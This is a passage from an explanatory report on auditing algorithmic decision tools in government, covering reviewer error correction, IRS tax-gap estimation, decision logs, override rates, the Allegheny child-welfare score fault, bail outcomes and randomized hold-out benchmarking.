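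Judges also differ widely. Ho cites a 2013 report in which the share of disability claims that US Social Security judges granted ranged from 4% to 98%. Differences in the cases they heard could explain some of that range. This explanation is less convincing for New York's immigration judges, who granted between 6% and 91% of asylum claims even though the courts assigned cases without regard to their merits.

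### Quality review of veterans' appeals

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over veterans' benefits. For nearly 15 years, full-time staff attorneys there checked a random sample of 5–10% of judges' draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the board issued it.

Because the board chose drafts for review at random, researchers could compare reviewed and unreviewed cases to see whether review helped. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, using records of nearly 600,000 cases. They found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the higher court reversed the board.

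The board reported that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019) reports that when veterans appealed decisions that reviewers had passed as free of error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them. This suggests that reviewers were missing errors that the court would act on. It does not mean that three-quarters of all approved decisions were wrong, because veterans presumably appeal the weakest decisions more often.

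The researchers blame the board's standard, which was extremely deferential to the judge. A reviewer who asks whether a decision is defensible will find fewer errors than one who decides the case afresh. If reviewers catch only one error in five, a true error rate of 30% will appear as 6%, and the agency can report 94% accuracy. GAO later found that the board still checked a random sample of drafts each month for types of error the board had defined itself.

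### Detection-controlled estimation

Because examiners can miss unreported income, the IRS uses a statistical method called detection-controlled estimation to estimate how much more the best examiners would have found.

Suppose an agency divides 1,000 similar claims at random between two reviewers. One finds problems in 40 of her 500 claims and the other in 20 of his. Since the claims are similar, the gap probably comes from differences between the reviewers. The method takes the stronger reviewer's 8% as the benchmark and raises the estimated total from 60 problems to 80.

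The IRS version is more elaborate, because returns and examiners differ in many ways:

1. Analysts model how much income of each type taxpayers misreport, given what is on their returns.
2. They also model how much of it an examiner detects, using the examiner's job type, experience and individual record. An examiner generally needs at least 15 audited returns with the same type of income to have a separate record in the model.
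3. They estimate what a hypothetical best examiner would have detected on each return and add the difference to the actual result.

For tax years 2014–2016, adjusting for tax that examiners missed raised the estimate of individual income tax lost to underreporting from $145 billion a year to $278 billion, according to GAO. Almost half of the official figure is therefore tax that no examiner found. The part due to sole proprietors, who run unincorporated businesses on their own, rose from $34 billion to $80 billion.

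The adjustment also changes who appears to owe the money. For income tax and self-employment tax combined, the IRS calculated that taxpayers with true incomes under $50,000 accounted for 29% of underreported tax based on the examiners' findings alone, and 21% after the adjustment. Much of their income is wages, which are easy to check, so examiners miss less of it.

The method can err in either direction. If even the best examiners overlook something, the adjusted figure will be too low. In one IRS pilot, specialists in wealthy taxpayers and ordinary examiners independently reviewed the same returns, all with incomes above $30 million, and generally picked out different potential problems. The adjusted figure can also be too high, because the IRS assumes that every change its examiners recommend is correct. In the example above, if ten of the stronger reviewer's 40 findings were false, the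 method would wrongly count ten similar problems as missed by her colleague.

IRS officials told GAO that they could not easily test the adjustment because they cannot audit the same taxpayer twice. A benefits agency can test it more easily, since two reviewers can read the same file without troubling the claimant. The IRS's smaller samples are also a problem, because fewer examiners will reach the 15 returns that the model needs.

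In July 2025, the IRS told GAO that it was developing a new method with an outside group and planned to use it in a tax gap publication due in summer 2026. In mid-November 2026, EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* reported that the estimate for 2022 was still the most recent. Johnson writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the agency's chief executive was reviewing the data and methodology to see how much of the gap was "addressable". Johnson, who started the IRS's current tax gap research programme, accepts that a review may be justified but argues that it should not delay the scheduled estimates.

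### Correcting for reviewer error

If an agency knows how often its reviewers make each kind of mistake, it can correct the error rate they report. Let p be the true error rate, s the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch, and f the share of sound decisions that they wrongly fault. Then:

reported rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose 5% of 10,000 decisions are wrong, and reviewers catch 70% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly fault 3% of the sound ones. They catch 350 of the 500 wrong decisions and fault 285 of the 9,500 sound ones. They report 635 errors, or 6.35%, and 45% of those findings are false. The reported rate is fairly close to the true 5% because the missed errors and false findings partly cancel out. But an agency that used the 635 findings to correct decisions or retrain its model would be acting on 285 false ones.

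Rearranging the equation gives the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

Here that is (6.35% − 3%) / (70% − 3%), or 5%. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to correct for imperfect medical tests.

The formula fails completely if s equals f, because reviewers are then as likely to fault a sound decision as a wrong one. It also becomes unreliable when problems are rare. Reviewers in the running caseload faulted 2% of the unflagged claims, which gave an estimate of 360 missed cases. If they catch 70% of problems, the corrected estimate depends heavily on how often they fault sound claims:

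| Sound claims wrongly faulted | Corrected problem rate | Missed cases among 18,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.9% | 510 |
| 0.5% | 2.2% | 390 |
| 1% | 1.4% | 260 |
| 2% | 0% | 0 |
| 3% | −1.5% | Impossible result |

In the last row, reviewers would wrongly fault about nine of 300 sound claims on average, so six findings would be no evidence of missed cases. Choosing between these rows requires a precise estimate of f, which takes a large sample. If f is 3%, estimating it to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 cases known to be sound, more than the 600 in the whole audit.

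Investigating the findings themselves takes less work. Reviewers found problems in only six unflagged claims, so auditors could examine all six thoroughly and discard any false findings. They would then need to estimate only the share of problems that reviewers miss, by gathering fuller evidence on a random sample of the cleared claims. Even if s and f are known exactly, dividing by 0.67 makes the margin of error about one and a half times as wide.

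The correction is still needed when reviewers agree often. In the 5% example, two reviewers who made their mistakes independently would give the same answer in 92% of cases, mostly because they would both clear the many sound ones. But the second reviewer would confirm only 40% of the first one's findings, which is the more useful figure to report. If a third reviewer with the same error rates settled the disagreements, the panel would catch 78% of errors and wrongly fault about 0.3% of sound cases. The share of findings that were false would fall from 45% to 6%. In practice the improvement will be smaller, because reviewers with the same training and the same incomplete file tend to make the same mistakes.

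A single correction also assumes that reviewers are equally accurate for every kind of case. *Who Decides if AI is Fair?* (Mishra and Gorana, 2021) shows how this assumption can be wrong. To score speech-recognition software from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the researchers recorded 112 students in India speaking English and hired people to transcribe the recordings. The transcribers, who lived in cities, corrected rural students' grammar despite instructions not to. The software transcribed the students' actual words, so it appeared to make more mistakes with rural speakers. The gap disappeared after the researchers corrected the transcripts in two further rounds. Auditors who compare groups of claimants therefore need to check their reviewers' accuracy within each group.

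### When the rule or the target is wrong

Reviewers can establish whether a decision broke the agency's rule, but the same method cannot show whether the rule is good or whether the model predicts the right thing.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, describe a fictional US state that replaces its minimum driving age with a risk score. Accidents are rare, so the developers use speeding violations as a proxy for risk. Auditors could draw 300 refused applications at random, check every score against the state's threshold and find no errors, even if speeding violations were a poor guide to who would crash. Wang and colleagues call this problem target-construct mismatch, meaning that what the model predicts differs from what policymakers care about.

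The mismatch is one of seven objections they raise to predictive optimization, their term for using machine learning to predict people's futures and basing decisions about them on the predictions. Another is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, because an official can know who is at risk without knowing what would help. They examined eight real applications and found at least partial evidence for all seven objections in each one. They conclude that such systems should be presumed illegitimate and that developers should have to justify them.

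Their argument applies less directly to the model in the running caseload, which estimates whether a claim already contains a mistake under existing rules. Reviewers can look up those rules and check the facts. A model that scores reports of child maltreatment for the risk of future harm fits their definition much better. No rule settles which families officials should investigate, so the reference decision is largely the reviewers' own judgement of what a good official would have done. A low error rate in such an audit would mean that staff and reviewers judge cases alike, but they could share a mistaken idea of risk.

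Even if King County's inspectors had agreed on how to apply their detailed food code, that would not have shown that applying it prevents illness. Ho and Elias describe the evidence linking inspection scores to outbreaks as mixed. The county phased in the display of restaurant ratings based on its inspections so that researchers could measure the effect on health. After 18 months, they had found no appreciable effect on foodborne illness.

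## Comparing staff decisions with the model's recommendations

Once reviewers have reached a reference decision on each sampled case, auditors can compare it with the model's recommendation and the official's decision. The comparison shows how often staff corrected the model's mistakes and how often they replaced a good recommendation with a bad decision. For this to work, the agency has to record what the official saw on the screen, and what they thought before looking at it, while they are handling the case, because nobody can reliably reconstruct either months later.

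### The decision log

A decision log is a record of how staff handled each recommendation. It should contain at least the following:

| What to log | Why auditors need it |
|---|---|
| The recommendation and score as displayed, with the model version | Another version may score the same case differently |
| The data the model used | Case records change after the decision |
| When the official opened the recommendation, or that there was none | An official who decided before opening it did not follow it |
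| The official's view before seeing it | Staff may agree with the model independently or defer to it |
| The official's view afterwards and the final decision | A supervisor may change the outcome |
| The reason for the decision | Auditors can check it against the file |

Auditors cannot always recover a displayed score by running the model again. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model to score calls to its child-welfare hotline, and for a time a fault caused the system to display wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault. The researchers could study its effects only because they had the scores that staff saw. Some recalculated scores also differed from the displayed ones because facts about the case had changed, such as who the county believed had harmed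 the child.

The log should include cases without a recommendation. About 7.5% of the Allegheny referrals had no score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Douglas County, Colorado, the scoring program ran once a day at the close of business, so some referrals that arrived after 5 p.m. had no score. If auditors counted such cases as agreement with the model, the override rate would look lower than it was.

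Agencies are most likely to find it burdensome to record the official's first view, but this entry can change how an override rate is interpreted. Suppose two officials each follow 95 out of 100 recommendations. The first official initially agreed with the model in 94 cases and switched to its answer in one. The second initially disagreed in 30 cases and switched in 25 of them. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the second official defers to the model far more. Comparing those 25 switches with the reference decisions would show whether they were improvements.

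To save time, an agency could ask staff for an initial decision in only a random share of cases, before showing them the model's recommendation. Asking may affect the final decision, since staff who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to abandon it. Fogliato and colleagues describe mixed results from attempts to improve people's use of algorithms, including asking for their own decision first.

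### Reasons for agreeing and disagreeing

If officials have to explain only their overrides, agreeing with the model is less work. Suppose an official receives 40 recommendations a day and each explanation takes three minutes. Rejecting ten recommendations then takes half an hour longer than accepting all 40. An official with a backlog therefore has a reason to accept doubtful recommendations, and those doubts will not appear in the log.

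The UK Home Office's tool for immigration enforcement, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends the next action on a case, and officials accept or reject the recommendation. Rejecting appears to take more work than accepting. The campaign group Privacy International sought documents about the tool through freedom of information requests. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and that they can change a rejection for longer than an acceptance. It argues that officials under pressure may therefore rubber-stamp recommendations.

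The Home Office's defence appears in ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office on a request for documents about the IPIC tool. The Home Office said that it encouraged staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and set no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It also said that accepting a recommendation did not carry out the action, which staff still had to enter in another system. IPIC applies business rules and "is not trained", so it is apparently not a machine-learning model, but the incentive would be the same if it were.

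These safeguards do not remove the difference in effort. The documents are good evidence of an incentive to agree, but to measure its effect, reviewers would have to decide afresh a random sample of cases in which staff accepted the recommendation. The annual check that the Home Office described instead draws a random sample of data from a feature or business rule, which could reveal a faulty rule but not whether staff would have noticed it.

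An agency can make accepting a recommendation take as much effort as rejecting it by asking for reasons in both cases. If that takes too long, the system could select one case in five at random before the official responds, and require the official to explain the decision, whatever it is. Staff may still paste in stock phrases such as "professional judgement", so the form should ask for a fact that auditors can check, such as "the employer confirmed the dates by telephone".

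### Why the override rate proves little

Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations. Staff override 50, and reviewers conclude that they were right to override 40 of those. This looks like good oversight, but the same figures are compatible with very different results:

| | Model wrong 50 times | Model wrong 200 times |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 50 | 50 |
| Overrides that were right | 40 | 40 |
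| Wrong recommendations followed | 10 | 160 |
| Error detection rate | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong final decisions | 20 | 170 |

The wrong final decisions include the ten cases in which staff overrode a correct recommendation.

The two columns differ in the 950 recommendations that staff followed, of which about 1% were wrong in the first column and 17% in the second. Auditors who reviewed all 50 overrides would therefore still not know which column applies. A random sample of 200 followed cases would contain about two wrong recommendations in the first column and 34 in the second.

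The calculation uses the same weights as any other stratified sample:

error detection rate = C / (C + M)

Here C is the number of wrong recommendations that staff overturned, and M is the estimated number that they followed. Suppose reviewers examine all 50 overrides and 200 of the 950 followed cases, and find that the recommendation was wrong in 40 of the overrides and eight of the followed cases. Each followed case in the sample represents 4.75 cases, so M is 8 × 4.75, or 38, and the error detection rate, C / (C + M), is 40 / 78, or 51%. The exact interval for eight in 200 is about 1.7% to 7.7%, which gives a detection rate between roughly 35% and 71%. A larger sample of followed cases would narrow this range.

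Auditors should also calculate the rate separately for flagged and unflagged cases. Suppose that in the running caseload a flag means "this claim is wrong" and that staff judged every flagged claim correctly. They overturned all 1,400 mistaken flags but caught none of the estimated 360 missed cases, because nobody opened those claims. The combined detection rate would be 80%, although the rate was 100% for flagged claims and zero for unflagged ones.

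### Agreement in Poland and Catalonia

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a system that assigned unemployed people to one of three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Frontline staff interviewed each person at a computer and the system scored each entry from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, a publication on technology and human rights. HIIG, a German internet research institute, reports that profile I covered 2% of unemployed people, profile II 65% and profile III 33%, and that the rules made it difficult to change a person's profile. A low override rate would therefore be poor evidence that staff agreed with the system. It would also miss informal overrides, since staff who disliked a result could in principle change an answer to one of the questions.

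Prison staff in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess inmates, including for parole. Professionals interview each inmate at least every six months and enter their findings on a set list of risk factors, and the program rates the inmate's risk as low, medium or high. They can reject the rating, but their own evaluation seems to match it in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. Eticas Foundation, which examines the social effects of algorithms, infers that staff usually accept the rating by default.

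Staff may agree with the program partly because they supply its inputs. A psychologist who considers an inmate dangerous will probably record more risk factors, and the program will then return a higher risk score. To tell whether staff deferred to the program or reached the same view themselves, an audit could have a second professional, who hasn't seen the program's result, assess a random sample of the inmates on whom staff and program agreed.

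### The Allegheny score fault

The fault in Allegheny County's tool let researchers observe how officials responded to wrong scores in real cases. Hotline workers there decide whether to "screen in" a report of child abuse or neglect (send it for investigation). The county introduced the tool in August 2016. For each child in a report, the tool estimates the risks of removal from home and of another report, and converts each to a score from 1 to 20. The worker sees the highest score. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool also displays a mandatory flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen the report out.

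The fault occurred because database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs. Most displayed scores were still correct or close to correct. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared decisions on families whose displayed scores had been too low, too high or correct. They published an initial analysis in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) and a longer one two years later with the same main title.

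Staff took the tool into account. The later analysis covered 12,680 referrals from before its launch and 10,946 from afterwards, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate. The share screened in rose from 65% to 77% among families whose recalculated score warranted a mandatory flag, and fell from 61% to 49% among the others.

Staff were also good at spotting families whose displayed score was too low. Among referrals in the 2020 paper with displayed scores between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. After investigation, the county accepted more than half of the underestimated families for services, compared with 15% of the others, so the extra investigations seem to have been justified.

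The results for wrong mandatory flags are less reassuring. Workers screened out 43% of the referrals with a wrong flag, but they also screened out 34% of all referrals with a displayed flag, so their overrides were only slightly concentrated on the mistakes. The 2022 analysis had only 41 wrongly flagged referrals. Its estimates suggested that a wrong flag made an investigation more likely, but the result did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. A plausible reason for workers to follow a wrong flag is that overriding it requires a supervisor's approval, which makes agreement easier than disagreement, as IPIC's explanations do.

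The fault did not affect families at random. Other facts about the case partly predicted the size of the error, so workers may have been responding to real differences in risk between the groups. To reduce this problem, Fogliato and colleagues compared referrals with the same correct score, adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were still about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low. Among investigated families, the odds of acceptance for services or a reopened case were nearly three times as high. Workers had apparently noticed risks that even the correct score did not reflect. But the county learned these outcomes only for families it investigated, so nobody knows how many families with scores that were too low it should have investigated but didn't.

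The study also tests only one kind of model error, scores that were wrong because the model received incorrect inputs. A correctly calculated score can still be a poor guide to what will happen to a child. The input errors were relatively easy to catch because workers could see the family's true history in the county's records even when the model had received zeros. They would have had no such discrepancy to notice if the model had learned a misleading pattern from its training data.

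Many of the workers had also learned to screen calls without a score, and Fogliato and colleagues ask whether staff hired later would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of a child-abuse hotline affected by such errors, found no evidence that more experienced workers compensated for them better. This is a mildly encouraging sign for later hires, although years of experience are not the same as having worked without the tool.

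Evidence from the courts suggests that people may catch errors in one direction more readily than in the other. Fogliato and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which Bushway and others examined mistakes in Maryland's sentencing recommendations. Judges became more lenient when the recommended sentence for a violent offence was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. An overall error detection rate would not show this difference.

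### Recorded discussions in Douglas County

The Allegheny researchers knew what workers decided but not how they reached those decisions. Eiermann and colleagues obtained transcripts of 41 meetings in which child-welfare teams in Douglas County discussed 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned some of the teams to use a risk score. It instructed those teams to review the family's history and the new report, reach an initial assessment, and only then open the score. The transcripts therefore contain what a good decision log would record, the teams' assessments before and after they saw the score.

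The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score, both towards further action. In one, the team had planned to screen out an allegation of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker urged colleagues to take the uncertainty about the child's injuries more seriously. In the other, a score of 20 led the team to alert colleagues who were already working with the family. The total of 207 includes reports discussed by teams that had no score, so it can't be used to calculate how often high scores changed decisions.

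Caseworkers did not question scores that matched their own view. When a score surprised them, they usually looked for faults in the tool instead of reconsidering the case. They argued that the tool put too much weight on a family's past or on particular factors such as alcohol, and had too little information about the present. They also found scores in the middle of the range useless for a yes-or-no decision.

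Some of the caseworkers' criticism was well founded. The model did not use the new report, so an injury described there could not affect the score. But caseworkers also expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the model did not use them. If staff log their reasons for overriding the score, auditors can separate overrides based on information the model lacked from those based on a misunderstanding of the model.

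The study measures how much the score influenced staff, but not whether they were right to resist it. A score of 20, the highest, meant a child had a 35% chance of placement outside the home within two years, so most children with that score would not be placed in that time. The need for an investigation also differs from the chance of a later placement. A team that screened out a report with a score of 19 may therefore have made a good decision. The caseworkers were using a new tool and knew that researchers were recording them, so their behaviour may not be typical of other agencies or of their own later work.

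### When outcomes exist for only some decisions

Reviewers can investigate a benefit claim to learn whether an official was right to override the model. Bail decisions are harder to check because courts observe only whether released defendants return, a problem known as selective labels. If a judge detains a defendant whom the model recommended releasing, the court never learns whether the defendant would have returned, so its records can reveal mistaken releases but not mistaken detentions.

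Analysts can estimate some of the missing outcomes if a court uses quasi-random assignment, which means assigning cases to judges in a way that is close to random, such as by rota. The judges' caseloads are then alike on average, so differences in their results come from the judges. Analysts can use differences in leniency to test the judges' overrides, as they do to test a model in contraction, the method described earlier.

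In the following invented example, the model recommended release for all 1,000 defendants, and two judges overrode it by detaining some of them:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 500 | 500 |
| Detained | 100 | 200 |
| Released | 400 | 300 |
| Released and failed to appear | 60 | 36 |

Judge A released 100 more defendants than Judge B and had 24 more failures to appear. If their caseloads are alike, and Judge B detains everyone Judge A would detain plus another 100, about 24% of those extra defendants would have failed to appear. The rate among all the defendants Judge A released was 15%. The extra people Judge B detained were therefore riskier, on average, than a random selection of those Judge A released, though about three-quarters of them would have returned to court.

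To evaluate all the overrides, the analyst needs to know how many people would have failed to appear if a judge had released everyone. Failures to appear were 7.2% of the caseload at a release rate of 60% and 12% at a rate of 80%. If this trend continues in a straight line, a judge who released all 500 people would have had 84 failures, or 16.8%. Judge A's 100 overrides would then have prevented 24 failures, and Judge B's 200 would have prevented 48. A judge's overrides can be better than chance and still worse than the model's ranking, so the analyst can also estimate how many failures would have been prevented by detaining the same number of people, starting with those the model scored as riskiest.

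This comparison depends on how the court assigns cases. Suppose Judge B receives more serious cases, and 110 of her 500 defendants would have failed to appear if released. Her overrides then prevented 74 failures rather than 48. If she instead receives easier cases, with only 60 potential failures, her overrides prevented 24. The court's records would be identical in both situations, so an analyst who wrongly assumed random assignment could credit her with too much skill or too little. Comparing the judges' caseloads by age, charge and criminal record can reveal an uneven assignment, but it cannot rule out unrecorded differences.

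Other assumptions can fail even with a proper rota. A stricter judge may release some people whom a more lenient one would detain. A judge may also affect attendance in other ways, for example by explaining the court date more clearly. And the straight line is a guess about defendants whom neither judge released. The estimate is more credible if the court has many judges, including some who release nearly everyone.

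Many agencies deliberately give difficult cases to specialists, so this method can't be used for those cases. Adjusting statistically for each worker's habits, as in the Allegheny analysis, does not make these assignments random. An agency that wants to learn from its overrides could randomly assign the cases that any of its staff can handle. It could also randomly withhold the recommendation in some cases, which tests the model's effect more directly.

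### Useful discretion or added error

Supporters of discretion argue that officials know things the model does not. The Allegheny results support them, at least for families whose displayed scores were too low. Fogliato and colleagues also calculated that the tool, choosing the same number of referrals by itself, would have screened in 66% of referrals involving Black children and 51% of the others. Workers using the tool screened in 62% and 53%, a gap of nine percentage points rather than 15. The gap had also been nine points before the tool was introduced, so the workers kept the tool from widening it. A smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were more accurate, because the two groups may have differed in their need for an investigation.

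Discretion can also bring in bias. Fogliato and colleagues cite Albright (2019), who found that judges more often overrode predictions of low or moderate risk when the defendant was Black. Auditors should be careful with such comparisons, because override rates can differ for other reasons. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that staff screened in Black and white children at different rates for most risk scores. The study attributed the gap to differences in exposure to the score fault and in other features of the referrals.

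*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, 20 of which restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Green argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably provide this oversight, and that the policies therefore give agencies a false sense of security and shift the blame for a bad algorithm onto junior staff.

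Both sides can be right about the same agency, because overrides can improve decisions even when staff miss most of the model's errors. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, staff corrected 40 of the model's errors and introduced ten of their own. Forbidding overrides would have led to 30 more wrong decisions, whether the model was wrong 50 times or 200 times. But if the model was wrong 200 times, staff missed 160 of its errors, and the agency could not reasonably present its staff as an adequate safeguard. Auditors can judge whether overrides help by reviewing the overrides alone, but they also need to review the cases in which staff agreed with the model to judge whether staff catch enough of its errors.

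The average can also hide large differences between officials. The 50 overrides might include 40 by one official who was right 38 times and ten by another who was right twice. Restricting everyone's discretion would then lose the benefit of the first official's good judgement. But ten overrides are weak evidence about any individual, and an official who handles unusual cases may have good reason to disagree with the model more often. The counts also give all errors equal weight, although wrongly denying a family its income may do far more harm than paying for one day too many.

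*Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) argues that audits of fraud-detection tools should examine how people use them as well as whether the model is accurate. Green would go further and require agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence for public review. A pilot could supply the evidence if the agency logged every recommendation and had reviewers decide random samples of cases where staff followed the recommendation and cases where they overrode it. The sample of followed cases would need to be large enough to distinguish a detection rate of 80% from one of 20%.

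## Deciding some cases without the model

Comparing decisions with recommendations shows how often staff corrected the model, but not what they would have decided without it. To find out, an agency needs a hold-out, a random set of cases that staff decide without the model.

### Prospective benchmarking

In what Engstrom and Ho call prospective benchmarking, an agency sets up the comparison when it adopts the tool, so it doesn't have to reconstruct one later. Besides the test of the Insight software described earlier, they propose that the Securities and Exchange Commission investigate some cases without risk scores. They also suggest that the Patent and Trademark Office turn off its trademark search software for a random set of applications. An applicant could alter a logo so that the software doesn't find a similar one, but an examiner searching by hand might still notice the resemblance.

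Other comparisons are less reliable, though they are easier to arrange. For example, the Social Security Administration compared branches that had volunteered to group similar cases by computer with branches that had refused. Engstrom and Ho point out that the volunteers could have done better simply because their managers were more committed.

Comparing results before and after adoption has a similar weakness. In 2017, Dane County in Wisconsin began giving a risk score to the officials who decide on bail. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) lists other changes the county made around the same time. It shortened the average wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48, stopped requiring drug tests for every defendant and expanded text-message reminders of court dates. Any of these changes could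 have affected how many people missed court, but with a hold-out they affect both groups.

Suppose the benefits agency in the running caseload holds out 4,000 of its 20,000 claims from the model. Among the other 16,000, the model selects 1,600 to check, and staff confirm problems in 480. Among the 4,000 held out, caseworkers pick 400 to check and confirm problems in 80. The agency therefore confirms 30 problems per 1,000 claims with the model and 20 without it.

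Because the agency drew the hold-out at random, both groups should have started with about the same share of problems, so each extra problem found with the model is one fewer missed. Across 20,000 claims, the model would prevent about 200 missed cases a year, with a 95% range of roughly 100 to 300. The agency can calculate this without knowing how many problems either group contained. The hold-out means missing about 40 problems that the model would have caught.

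Engstrom and Ho answer three objections:

- Staff who have worked with Insight may look for the faults it flags and overlook others. Engstrom and Ho suggest including people with long experience from before the tool.
- Staff who fear for their jobs may work unusually hard on the hold-out, while those who like the tool may do the opposite. Engstrom and Ho reply that extra care could reveal errors the tool should learn to catch, and that teams are less likely than individuals to distort the result.
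- An agency should use a good tool for every case. Engstrom and Ho reply that the agency doesn't yet know how good the tool is.

The third reply is persuasive for a new tool, but the other two could undermine the comparison. A team of veterans taking extra care would do better than a normal office without the tool, making the tool look less useful than it is. An agency that wants to know what the tool adds should give both groups of cases to the same mix of staff, with the same time for each case.

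### The legal argument

Engstrom and Ho propose benchmarking because they think ordinary US administrative law cannot properly check these tools. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, lets the public comment on some proposed rules and challenge some decisions in court. But the public comments before anyone has seen the tool in use, and the agency may later retrain the model. Courts usually correct the error in one person's case and have few ways to look for the same error in other cases.

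One example is a lawsuit in Arkansas, where the state had begun using an algorithm instead of nurses to assess how much home care disabled people needed. The claimants' lawyer obtained the algorithm as a 21-page printout that was extremely hard to scrutinise. The court stopped the state from using it, but only because the state had failed to notify people of the change.

A hold-out, in which staff decide some cases without the model, tests the tool and the staff together. Access to the code would not do this, since it cannot show whether officials exercise judgement or simply approve what the tool recommends. A hold-out also works when a contractor keeps the code secret, and the agency can write the required performance into the contract.

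Engstrom and Ho see four ways to bring about benchmarking. Congress could require it or tell courts to defer to agencies that do it. The President could order it. Courts could rule that relying on an unbenchmarked tool is "arbitrary and capricious", the standard for striking down poorly reasoned agency decisions, but many people affected by enforcement tools cannot get a court to hear their case. Agencies could also benchmark voluntarily, but Engstrom and Ho doubt many will, because agencies have little incentive to discover that a tool has failed.

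*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) adds a constitutional argument. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, courts judge a procedure partly by its risk of wrongly depriving someone of a benefit. An agency that has never measured its tool's errors cannot state that risk. Michigan accused nearly 40,000 benefit applicants of fraud using an automated system with an error rate of 93%. A state appeals court held that using the untested system violated the state constitution's guarantee of due process.

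The Michigan ruling supports testing in general but not hold-outs (cases decided without the model) in particular, because reviewing a few dozen of the accusations would have exposed the 93% error rate. Agencies need a hold-out when the tool is plausible but they don't know whether staff do better with it than without it.

### How many cases the comparison needs

The number of cases depends mainly on how small a difference the agency wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the error rates without and with the model, the number needed in each group is about:

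n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none and an 80% chance (called power) of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. To distinguish a 10% error rate from an 8% one, the agency needs about 3,200 cases in each group. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% would take about 430 cases in each group, and detecting a fall from 10% to 9% would take about 13,500.

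A reference decision on all 6,400 cases would take more than ten times as many reviews as the audit of 600 in the running example. The agency could avoid most of them by having two officials decide each case separately, one with the model and one without. If they give the same yes-or-no answer, both are right or both are wrong, so the case does not affect the difference in error rates. If they disagree in 8% of cases, about 1,600 cases would give the same statistical power as the 6,400, and reviewers would have to decide only the 130 or so disagreements.

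Having two officials decide the same case doubles the work, and only one of their decisions can take effect. An official who knows their decision won't count may take less care, so the agency should choose which one takes effect only after both have decided.

### Choosing what to randomise

An agency can randomise cases, officials or whole offices:

| What the agency randomises | Effect it isolates | Main weakness |
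|---|---|---|
| Cases | What the model adds when the same officials work with and without it | Officials may apply what they learned from the model to hold-out cases |
| Officials | What changes when someone regularly works with the model, including their habits | Officials differ, so the agency needs more cases |
| Offices | What changes across the whole operation, including supervision and queues | Few agencies have enough offices |

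Decisions by the same official tend to resemble one another, so 200 cases from one person contain less information than 200 from different people. To account for this, statisticians multiply the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per official and ρ measures how similar the results of one official's cases are. If each official decides 200 cases and ρ is only 0.02, the multiplier is about five. Each group then needs about 16,000 cases instead of 3,200, or 80 officials with the model and 80 without.

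The agency also has to decide how much of the model to remove. Normally, the model picks the claims to check and may also show caseworkers a score. Hiding only the score tests whether seeing it changes how caseworkers judge a claim. Letting caseworkers choose the claims tests whether the model is better than they are at finding claims worth checking. An agency that only hid the score might find no difference and abandon a model that was mainly useful for choosing claims.

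To hide the recommendation along with the score, the agency can mix some unflagged claims into the queue, as for a blind review.

A permanent hold-out can show whether the model's benefit is shrinking, and it keeps staff in practice. But if it covers only 5% of the 20,000 claims, collecting 3,200 will take more than three years. A larger hold-out with a fixed term limits how long claims are decided without the model and produces an answer sooner, provided that the agency waits for it. Dane County ended randomization four years before its trial's final results came out. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that from January 3, 2020 the county would print the score for eligible defendants in custody.

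### The bail trial in Dane County

Soon after an arrest, a Dane County court commissioner decides whether the person can leave on a signature bond, a promise to return to court, or must first deposit cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal history to score, from 1 to 6, the risk that they will miss court and the risk that they will commit a new offence. It also flags a raised risk of violence. A second set of rules uses the scores to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

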